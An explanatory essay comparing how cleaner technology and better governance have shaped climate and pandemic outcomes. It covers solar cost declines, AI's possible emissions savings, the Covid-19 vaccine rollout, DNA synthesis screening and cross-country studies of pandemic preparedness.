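Storing enough electricity for a windless week is still expensive, though storing it for a few hours is now cheap. A battery that cost $100 for each kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasted 15 years would add about 2 cents to each kilowatt-hour delivered if it were used 300 times a year. If it were used only five times a year, during long calm spells, it would add $1.33. Modelling in *The design space for long-duration energy storage in decarbonized power systems* (Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the cost would have to fall to $20 or less for each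 kilowatt-hour of capacity before such storage greatly reduced the price of clean power.

Carbon removal is furthest from the scale required. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by growing trees. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, removed little more than a million tonnes a year in the early 2020s. Removing 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion at $100 a tonne, or $160 trillion at $500 a tonne, which is more than the world's annual economic output.

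Earlier emissions cuts would have avoided much of the need to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At the current rate, emissions add another 200 billion tonnes every five years. Existing technology could have solved the problem, but because of political delay, solving it now requires new technology.

### How solar power became cheap

According to the IPCC, the cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019, wind power by 55% and lithium-ion batteries by 85%. Such falls are usually described with a learning curve. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made doubles, their price drops by about 20%, so after *n* doublings it is 0.8^*n* times what it was. The world's solar capacity has doubled about 11 times since 2000, which by this rule should have reduced prices by 91%, but they fell even further.

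A learning curve can't show what caused the fall, since cheaper panels also sell better. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) therefore wrote the cost of a panel as an equation, with terms such as its efficiency, the price and amount of silicon, and the size of the factory. They calculated how much each change had contributed to a 97% fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Research mattered most over the whole period, but after 2001 larger factories mattered almost as much. They attribute about 60% of the fall to government policies that expanded the market, which gave companies a reason to do research and build those factories.

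These policies came from several countries in turn. The United States paid for solar research after the 1973 oil crisis. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for 20 years, and by the mid-2010s its electricity customers were paying roughly €10 billion a year for solar power. Chinese manufacturers, with help from cheap land and loans, then built factories large enough to supply the world.

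The simple theory of free-riding does not easily explain Germany's decision. A government that cared only about national costs and benefits might have waited for someone else to make solar panels cheap. But the guaranteed price also benefited some Germans, including farmers and homeowners with panels on their roofs, who then had a reason to defend it.

Public policy did less for batteries at first. Makers of camcorders, laptops and phones provided the early market. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) attributes more than half of the fall in cost between the late 1990s and early 2010s to research, mainly in chemistry and materials. Government support for electric cars, above all in China, became important later.

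### What lower prices did to politics

Britain provides unusually direct evidence that cheaper technology changes what governments will promise. In 2008 Parliament set a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050, expecting this to cost 1% to 2% of national output in that year. In 2019 its official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, reported that technology had become cheap enough for the same 1% to 2% to pay for a cut of 100%. The government adopted the new target within two months. Large climate protests that spring probably helped too, but cheaper technology let politicians promise more without accepting a higher cost.

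Households and businesses in Pakistan turned to solar power largely without waiting for the government. Electricity was expensive and power cuts were frequent, so they bought cheap Chinese panels. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its national power system. Few of these buyers were trying to stop climate change, and none of them needed a treaty. The government's main problem was how to pay for the grid once its best customers began to leave.

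According to UNEP, solar and wind have grown faster worldwide than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker finds that clean sources met all growth in electricity demand in 2025. Sadasivam (2025) describes in *2025* how other countries, led by China, rapidly built renewables even as the United States withdrew.

UN climate negotiators still worked by consensus, yet the climate outlook improved because engineers made clean power cheap. This is strong evidence against the claim that more intelligence would barely improve safety. However, the engineers succeeded partly because a few governments had paid for solar panels when they were expensive. Better governance therefore helped make clean power cheap, which in turn made climate change easier to govern.

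But low prices don't overcome every obstacle. In the United States, which has excellent sites for solar and wind, the federal government has tried to block renewable projects while subsidising coal. Cheap solar panels also do little to cut emissions from cement or aviation. Rogelj notes that, apart from a few goals for renewables, none of the goals governments set after Paris for economic change is on track.

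### What AI could contribute

Nicholas Stern, the economist who led an influential British review of climate costs in 2006, has published one of the most optimistic estimates of how much AI could cut emissions. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Stern, Romani and colleagues examine electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger vehicles, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. They estimate how much AI would speed up the spread of low-carbon products, compared with a forecast of what would happen anyway, and conclude that it could reduce yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035.

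The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) is more cautious. It calculates what would happen if existing uses of AI, such as adjusting a building's heating or an industrial process, became widespread. This would cut emissions from energy in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes, or roughly 5%. The IEA leaves out possible scientific breakthroughs because it has no good way to predict them.

| Use of AI | Estimated saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What it mainly requires |
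|---|---|---|
| Electricity (Stern and colleagues) | 1.8 | Adoption by grid operators and power companies |
| Meat and dairy (Stern and colleagues) | 0.9–3.0 | Better substitutes, then willing consumers |
| Passenger vehicles (Stern and colleagues) | 0.5–0.6 | Some invention, mostly adoption |
| Existing uses across energy (IEA) | 1.4 | Adoption |

The two estimates overlap, so adding them would count some savings twice. Nearly all of the range in the Stern estimate comes from food. AI might help companies design a convincing substitute for cheese, but people would still have to like it and buy it.

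The IEA's saving equals about 9% of the 16-billion-tonne gap in 2035, and the Stern estimate equals 20% to 34%. For the smaller 2°C gap, the shares are 23% and 53% to 90%. These shares are probably too high, because some countries may already be counting on the same improvements to meet their pledges.

The IEA warns that nothing currently under way would ensure such widespread adoption. The obstacles it lists are missing data, poor digital infrastructure, a shortage of skills, restrictive rules, security concerns and resistance to change. Stern and colleagues likewise argue that markets alone won't direct AI towards these uses and that governments will have to take an active part.

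Power lines show how AI can avoid one political obstacle and meet another. A new line may take ten years to build, much of it spent on permits and disputes with landowners. Operators usually limit existing lines to a fixed load that is safe even on a hot, still day. Sensors and software can work out when a line is cool enough to carry more, and the IEA estimates that this could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity. But many American power companies earn a regulated profit on what they build, so they make more from an expensive line than from cheap software. A regulator would have to change the rules.

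AI also uses a lot of electricity. The IEA estimated that data centres consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and expected this to reach about 945 by 2030. Data centres' emissions from electricity would rise from about 180 million tonnes a year to 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if AI grew faster. Stern and colleagues allow for 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2025, the IEA expected spending on data centres that year to reach $580 billion, more than the $540 billion going into oil supply.

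Even the IEA's high figure is well below the 1.4 billion tonnes that AI could save. But the extra demand is already arriving, while the savings depend on thousands of companies and governments changing what they do. AI could also increase emissions indirectly, for example by making oil cheaper to find or by encouraging people to switch from trains to self-driving cars.

AI's largest contribution may be new technology, which neither estimate includes. AI systems have become much better at research since 2025, and they might find a cheaper battery for windless weeks, a better way to make hydrogen, or a cement that releases no carbon dioxide. These would address real gaps in technical capability. But a laboratory discovery has to pass testing, and someone has to pay for the first expensive factories, as German electricity customers did for solar panels.

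Policy also determines how cheap the invention has to be. Making a tonne of ordinary cement releases roughly 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If governments charged $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, a clean cement could cost up to about $60 more per tonne and still compete. Without such a charge, an AI system would have to find a clean cement at least as cheap as the ordinary kind, which is made by heating limestone.

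## The record on pandemics

Scientists at Moderna and the US government designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within two days of the virus's genome becoming public. It took about two and a half years for one in five people in the poorest countries to receive a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. Nearly all of that time went on testing, manufacturing, buying and sharing vaccines.

Covid-19 had a toll of seven million official deaths and 28 million "excess deaths", meaning deaths above the normal number, according to Cullinan (2026) in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*. Even so, it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 10,000 from natural pandemics and one in 30 from engineered ones.

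### From genome to vaccination

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the genome | 11 January 2020 | – |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| First volunteer receives it | 16 March 2020 | 63 days |
| Final trial begins | 27 July 2020 | 133 days |
| United States authorises it | 18 December 2020 | 144 days |
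| One in five people in low-income countries have had a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine | Mid-2022 | About 18 months |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days between the genome's release and American authorisation, so instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. The delay in releasing the genome was longer. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main international review of the early response, reports that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January, nine days before a sequence became public.

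The design was quick because researchers had already made most of the necessary discoveries. They had spent decades on vaccines for HIV, Ebola and cancer, and work on a related coronavirus had taught them how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. A better design could also have saved time later. At first, for example, Pfizer's vaccine needed storage at about −70°C, which few clinics in poor countries could provide.

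Testing was slow partly because a trial can't finish until enough participants have fallen ill. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases, 15,000 people receive the vaccine and 15,000 a placebo, and the vaccine halves the risk of illness. If one unprotected person in 200 falls ill each month, the trial takes about 40 days. If only one in 2,000 does, it takes more than 13 months. Researchers could shorten the wait with a blood measurement that reliably predicted protection, but they would have to discover one first. They could also deliberately infect consenting volunteers, if regulators and ethics committees allowed it.

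Governments saved time by paying for factories before they knew which vaccines worked. One American agency had invested $14 billion in Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests by November 2020. Spending more would probably have been worthwhile. The Independent Panel cites an estimate that the world would lose $10 trillion of output by the end of 2021, or more than $400 billion a month. If extra factories had prevented a tenth of one month's loss, they would have been worth about three times the agency's investment.

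Sharing the vaccines went much worse. Several rich countries secured enough doses to cover their populations twice over. COVAX, a scheme to supply vaccines to every country, aimed to buy 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped only 30 million by mid-March of that year. It had too little money early on, and a surge of infections in India reduced exports from one of the world's largest producers. In May 2021, fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

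Production was a limit at that point, but much less so by the end of the year, when people worldwide had received about 9 billion doses. The WHO wanted every country to have vaccinated 40% of its people by then. Meeting that target in low-income countries, which had roughly 700 million people, would have taken 560 million doses at two per person, or about 6% of the doses given worldwide. Only around one in ten people in those countries had received even a first dose. Supply became plentiful in 2022, and the obstacles were then mostly local, such as too few health workers and refrigerators, or little demand for protection from a disease that many people had already had. Coverage in those countries levelled off at about a third of the population.

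The vaccines still saved an estimated 2.5 million to nearly 20 million lives under the same governments that had failed to contain the virus. Even the low figure is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that more intelligence barely improves safety.

### Warnings received and ignored

Between the influenza pandemic of 2009 and Covid-19, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions made recommendations on pandemic preparedness in 16 reports. The Independent Panel found that governments never implemented most of the recommendations, and it blames the lack of a coalition powerful enough to push the reforms through. The cost of neglect was already visible in 2015, when an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, cost South Korea about $3.6 billion in lost tourism and emergency measures, or nearly $20 million for each of its 185 cases.

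The first warnings about Covid-19 spread quickly. On 30 December 2019, officials in Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about an unusual pneumonia, and the WHO heard of it the next day by three separate routes. On 30 January it declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert. The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, but it is most critical of what happened after the declaration. At that point only 98 people outside China were known to have the disease, and the WHO's expert committee said countries could still interrupt its spread. Most governments waited until March to act, and the Panel calls February "a lost month".

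A month's delay matters a lot when infections grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, an eight-day delay triples them, while a 30-day delay multiplies them by 64. An AI system that detected outbreaks a week sooner would have helped only if governments had used the extra week.

The Panel says governments delayed because they didn't fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less costly than acting. Better forecasts could help with the first problem, but the second is also one of political incentives. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. But a minister who takes it when the chance is 5% will look wasteful 19 times out of 20.

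Some governments with access to much the same information acted early, including those of New Zealand, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Several had been through the SARS outbreak of 2003. Preparedness scores had not predicted which countries would do well. A weakness of the comparison is that the Panel chose its 28 countries to include the best and worst results, so it knew the outcomes when it looked for explanations. The Panel also acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight.

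Even when people know that isolation works, some can't afford it. Cullinan describes a commission that studied 20 countries and found that protection failed where homes were overcrowded, work was insecure or people distrusted the authorities. In countries including Ethiopia and Indonesia, lockdowns left some households hungry within days. Wage support could have made the same rules workable, but only if governments could pay for it and find the people who needed it.

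### A treaty nobody can join yet

In 2021 the Independent Panel urged governments to adopt a pandemic convention within six months. They took four years, adopting the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they were still aiming for May 2027.

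The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The exchange has the structure of Fearon's commitment problem, because a country hands over the virus at once but the vaccine comes months later, when rich governments want it for their own voters. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected that it couldn't afford the resulting vaccines.

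Negotiators disagree about how to make the promise binding. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold samples and data and when a company's obligations should begin. More than 80 countries have submitted draft standard contracts. The alternative to standard contracts would be to set minimum requirements and have the WHO negotiate the details with each manufacturer. After the September talks, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that the mood was calm and some delegations saw no reason to rush.

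A better design might make the bargain easier. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that controlling access to samples gives poorer countries little leverage because companies can often get the virus elsewhere. Governments could enforce sharing when they authorise and buy the finished product, without proving whose sample a company used. A capable AI system might suggest many solutions of this kind. But the governments with the most valuable markets would have to enforce the rule during an emergency, when their own voters were waiting for doses.

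The United States won't join the pandemic treaty unless its policy changes. It stopped taking part in the talks in 2025 and on 22 January 2026 formally left the WHO, which had relied on it as its largest funder.

### The price of preparedness

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions. A July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), called the world "still insufficiently prepared". Campaigners quoted in allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration But Say* (2026) welcomed the vote but complained that the final text contains few measurable commitments. That text acknowledges an annual funding gap of about $15 billion for preparedness.

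The Independent Panel cites an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world $22 trillion in output between 2020 and 2025. Spending another $15 billion a year would therefore pay for itself, even without counting the deaths avoided, if it cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.07 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.93%. But each country would receive only part of the benefit of its own spending, and a finance minister can see the spending much more easily than the pandemic it prevents.

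Advocates are trying to change those politics. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that health officials and drug company executives at an October summit urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a matter of national security. The executives would profit from such spending, but the argument may persuade governments. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that fear of AI-assisted attacks has led the US government to revive biosecurity work it had cut. In 2025 the same administration cancelled nearly $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the kind of vaccine Moderna had designed in two days.

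### Where better technology would help

Technology could make the world much less dependent on quick political decisions. Some of what it needs already exists.

| Protection | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| One vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses | Discovery |
| A tested prototype vaccine for each dangerous family | Cost |
| Early detection by genetic sequencing | Cost, then acting on the results |
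| Cleaner indoor air | Adoption |
| Reusable respirators | Adoption |

Researchers have looked for a universal influenza vaccine for decades without finding one, because the parts of the virus that provoke the strongest immune response change quickly. Greater intelligence could make a large difference here. A more modest plan is to develop a vaccine against one member of each dangerous virus family and take it through early trials. If a relative of that virus appeared, scientists could adapt the vaccine and might skip months of testing. The obstacle is largely money, since companies can't expect many sales of a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet.

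Sequencing can detect a new virus because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to know what to look for. A commercial laboratory in China found signs of a new SARS-like coronavirus this way in December 2019. Routinely sequencing hospital samples or sewage is still expensive, because a rare virus is hidden among huge amounts of harmless material. Better software and cheaper machines would help lower the cost.

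Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne viruses whether or not anyone has identified them. In a common model, a person's chance of infection in a shared room is 1 − *e*^(−*k*/*Q*), where *Q* is the flow of clean air and *k* depends on things like the number of infectious people and how long everyone stays. If the chance is 30%, tripling the clean air lowers it to about 11%. Filters have worked for decades, but few building codes require enough of them, and a landlord who installs them pays for benefits that go mostly to tenants. Newer lamps that may be safe to shine directly on people need more testing in real buildings.

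Respirators that seal tightly around the face also work, and reusable versions can last for years. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Researchers could make them more comfortable, but the failure in 2020 was mainly poor planning. Governments had let the stockpiles they built after 2009 run down, and by April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

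### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Checking who buys custom-made DNA is one of the cheapest precautions against engineered pandemics. Laboratories order it from commercial suppliers, who can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces concern about these sales to cases such as the 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the buyer adequately. Leading suppliers responded with a voluntary screening scheme, but for many years the US government had no binding way to enforce screening.

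Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. If screening adds $5 to a $100 order, a rival that skips it can win customers by charging less. If every supplier has to screen, all of them can charge the extra $5. This helps explain why major American suppliers support a law that would cover them all.

In 2024 the US government took a step in that direction by making screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. They issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it won't take full effect until October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a clear improvement. Federally funded life scientists will have to use suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units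 of DNA, and report suspicious ones. A government institute will test the screening software, and scientists who break the rules can lose their funding.

Privately funded buyers remain outside the rule. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress could close the gap. Other countries have done less or have incomplete rules. Britain published guidance in 2024. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France regulates dangerous synthetic DNA without telling suppliers how to screen for it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes an international standard, also from 2024, that no country is obliged to adopt.

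This is close to a weakest-link problem, because one careless supplier could be enough. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep criminals from finding out which suppliers don't. Hopkins thinks screening could spread without a treaty. If the United States required it of every company selling there, foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply, much as trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the ozone treaty.

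### AI on both sides

AI can help people both misuse biology and defend against disease, because the two rely on much of the same knowledge. In 2025, leading AI models outscored expert virologists on a written test about solving practical laboratory problems. That year Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But in a randomised trial with about 150 novices, the research group Active Site found that AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve the chance of completing a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Models have since become far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

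In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins enough for some DNA screening software to miss them. The team warned suppliers and software makers before publishing, and updated programs caught most of the altered versions. Google DeepMind has since developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. The watermark could help only if the makers of design tools add it and suppliers check for it.

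Governments are starting to pay for defensive uses of AI. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) reports that the lab's funders include OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have a commercial interest in showing that defence can keep up with the threats their models make possible.

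Defending against misuse is harder than misuse itself because many people have to adopt a defence, while misuse may take only one person or a small group. Suppose that a dangerous capability and the defence against it each take 12 months to invent, and that the defence takes another 36 months to reach every supplier, laboratory and hospital that needs it. The world is exposed for those 36 months. If AI halves both research times, the exposure starts six months sooner but still lasts 36 months. Halving the adoption time would shorten the exposure to 18 months.

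Developers could also give trusted defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else. If that let the defenders invent the defence six months earlier, and adoption started immediately, the exposure would fall from 36 months to 30. But a developer that delays release may lose customers to one that doesn't, just as a DNA supplier that screens orders can lose business to a cheaper rival.

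## Comparisons across countries and surveys of experts

Covid-19 death rates differed widely even between nearby countries. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimate that by September 2021 the disease had killed more than 4 people in every 1,000 in Bulgaria, Namibia and Bolivia, but less than half that share in nearby Turkey, Angola and Colombia. All six governments could read the same published research, so that can't explain the difference. Governance might, but so might the age of the population, climate, luck or the way each country counted its dead.

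### The country that ranked first

The best-known measure of pandemic readiness is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners published in October 2019, just before Covid-19 appeared. It scores 195 countries out of 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, on their health systems, and on following international norms. It also scores their "risk environment", which includes the quality of their government and the state of their society.

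The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, but its Covid-19 death rate was then more than twice the global average, while Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway ranked lower and did better, according to *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern more widely. Countries with higher index scores tended to have reported somewhat more deaths per million up to July 2020 (a correlation of +0.31, on a scale from −1 to +1).

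It is hard to see how good laboratories could increase deaths. A likelier explanation for this result is that countries with good laboratories record more of their Covid-19 deaths. Another is that well-prepared countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations.

Age differences alone can reverse a ranking of countries by death rate. Suppose a virus kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. A country with 20% of its people over 65 would lose 0.24% of its population, and a country with 4% over 65 would lose about 0.09%. If the older country halved the death rate at every age, it would still lose 0.12% and look worse than the younger country that had done nothing.

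*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both problems in 183 countries. It used excess deaths instead of officially recorded ones, and divided each country's figure by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. The correlation between index scores and deaths was +0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths once age was taken into account.

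The correlation also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the correlation in major EU countries and Britain was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Vaccines may explain part of the later change.

These corrections reduce the paradox but don't settle how much preparedness helped. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or The Economist, the overall link with the index disappeared. They point out that the alternative estimates rely more on reported deaths, which poorly prepared countries tend to undercount. But some of Ledesma's co-authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps run the index. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*,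 studied 59 countries and found that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths only in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they compared countries at similar levels of development.

Age matters more in some comparisons than in others. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found that correcting for age barely changed the ranking of a selected group of countries. Most countries with death records detailed enough for such a study are fairly rich, so their populations probably differ less in age.

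### Laboratories and governments

The parts of the index are more informative about the governance claim than the total is. Ledesma and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each part. In a selection of these, the correlations for technical capacity differ greatly from those for the quality of government.

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
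| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Laboratory capacity for priority diseases | −0.15 |
| Capacity to test and approve new treatments and vaccines | −0.10 |

Government effectiveness could by itself account for 36% of the variation and laboratory capacity for about 2%, based on squaring their correlations. The link with government effectiveness remained after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income. The risk environment was also the only one of the six categories still associated with fewer deaths under all three sets of estimates. The United States had the highest total score but ranked 30th on risk environment among 57 high-income countries, and 41st on age-adjusted deaths.

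This pattern fits the claim that better governance would increase safety more than better knowledge would, but it doesn't prove it, because comparisons between countries are bad at detecting the value of knowledge that all of them share. For example, a country that can import a vaccine tested elsewhere doesn't need to approve one itself. Its own capacity to approve vaccines could then make little difference to its death rate, even though the world's capacity to invent and test them saved millions of lives.

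Geography also mattered. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared 47 islands with 142 other places. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people and the others 193, and an island's index score made no clear difference. Among the other places, their model predicts that one with 100 deaths per 100,000 would have had about 27 fewer if its score had been ten points higher. They think islands did well because they could control their borders. Border control also required a political decision, but it would have been much harder for a government with long land borders.

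Boyd and colleagues adjusted for income and corruption, and they cite a 2024 critique in which Dieleman, Hulland, Bollyky and others argue that studies of preparedness must account properly for national income. Income is hard to separate from governance because rich countries can afford better administrations, which may also have helped make them rich.

### Trust and infections

Bollyky and colleagues put less weight on preparedness and more on trust. They estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021 and the share of infected people who died. After adjusting for factors such as income, altitude and season, they compared these estimates with dozens of measures of preparedness, health care, politics and society.

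None of the preparedness indices was meaningfully linked to either result. Countries where people trusted the government had fewer infections, and so did countries where people said that "most people can be trusted". Less corruption also went with fewer infections, though the link was weaker.

Bollyky and colleagues calculated how much lower infections would have been worldwide if these links were causal and every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. Trust in government at that level would have reduced infections by 13% (plausible range 6% to 18%), and trust in other people by 40% (24% to 51%).

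A plausible explanation is that people are more likely to stay at home or wear a mask if they believe the advice and expect their neighbours to follow it, much as players in the laboratory games paid more when they expected others to pay. Higher trust also went with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, where vaccines were widely available. Bollyky told the IBJ that Vietnam should have failed by traditional measures of preparedness, but that its people's trust in government was among the highest in the world.

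These numbers make the evidence for cause and effect look much stronger than it is. The links with trust held both in the first ten months of the pandemic, before vaccines, and over the whole period to September 2021. But Bollyky and colleagues compared national figures and say their study wasn't designed to identify causes. Some of the trust surveys date from as late as 2021, so a government may have earned trust by handling the pandemic well. Low trust between people also tends to occur alongside inequality and corruption, and any of the three could be causing the harm. In a country where criticising the government is dangerous, people may claim more trust than they feel.

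The infection figures are also estimates, and some are extreme. They range from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan. The environmental, economic and trust measures in the main analysis left about 61% of the variation between countries unexplained.

Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between infections and government effectiveness, the measure that stood out in Ledesma's study of deaths. The two teams used different outcomes and adjustments, so both results could be correct, but together they don't identify one feature of good governance that a country could copy. Governments can influence trust in strangers, though it is not itself a policy. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and look for cases, which helped rebuild public confidence in the response.

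### Which climate policies worked

Comparing a country's emissions before and after a new climate law gives better evidence about causes than a single comparison between countries. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) makes this before-and-after comparison for about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

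Stechemesser and colleagues started with emissions, whereas most studies start with a policy and test whether it worked. For each country and sector, they modelled the emissions they would expect from economic output, population, weather and existing trends, using other countries as a control group. They then used a machine-learning method to find sudden, lasting drops that the model didn't account for. After finding a drop, they checked whether the country had adopted or tightened a policy within about two years of it.

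| Sector | Large drops found | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 23% |
| Transport | 19 | 13% |
| Industry | 16 | 18% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26% |

They found 69 drops and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. Together, the reductions totalled 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at most about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025.

About 70% of the drops coincided with two or more policies. Britain's electricity emissions fell sharply in 2015 and again in 2016. Earlier researchers had mostly credited a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013, but Britain had also supported renewables, tightened air pollution standards and announced the end of coal power. China's industrial emissions dropped in 2016. The country had been testing emissions trading since 2013, and had more recently cut fossil fuel subsidies and expanded finance for energy efficiency.

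The same policy can also have different effects in different places. The OECD's *What works* (2025), which draws on this research, reports that carbon pricing, regulation and subsidies tend to work well in developed countries. In developing countries, carbon prices haven't consistently reduced emissions from electricity, partly because the prices were too low. Governments may have set them that low for political reasons, not only because they lacked knowledge.

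Some of the 96% of climate policies that the method did not pick out may still have worked, because it detects only large, sudden drops in emissions and misses gradual ones. It also misses benefits that spread abroad. German subsidies helped make solar panels cheap everywhere, which reduced emissions in the countries that Germany would be compared with and would make the German policy look less effective than it was.

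Some of the 63 matches could also be coincidences. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would have roughly one every three years, so a search two years either side of a drop would often find a policy by chance. The British case is more convincing because other researchers had already found that the carbon price reduced emissions.

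Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that governments already know what to do about climate change. Engineers know how to build a wind farm, but Stechemesser and colleagues say that neither scientists nor policymakers agree on which policies cause large cuts in emissions. They describe a "knowledge gap" alongside the gap between emissions and climate targets. Hardly anyone had studied most of the policies behind the 21 drops in developing countries.

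A lack of capability limits governance here, so more intelligence could help. An AI system could collect laws from many more countries, check more combinations and look for the slow effects that this method misses. It would still have few examples to work with, because the number of countries is limited, and governments would still have to adopt its recommendations.

### What a survey of experts can show

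Surveys also offer evidence, though about beliefs rather than results. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Respondents assessed 28 global risks and rated how well international institutions could identify each one, reduce it and limit the damage. Higher scores mean better preparation.

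| Risk | Identifying it | Reducing it | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technology | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

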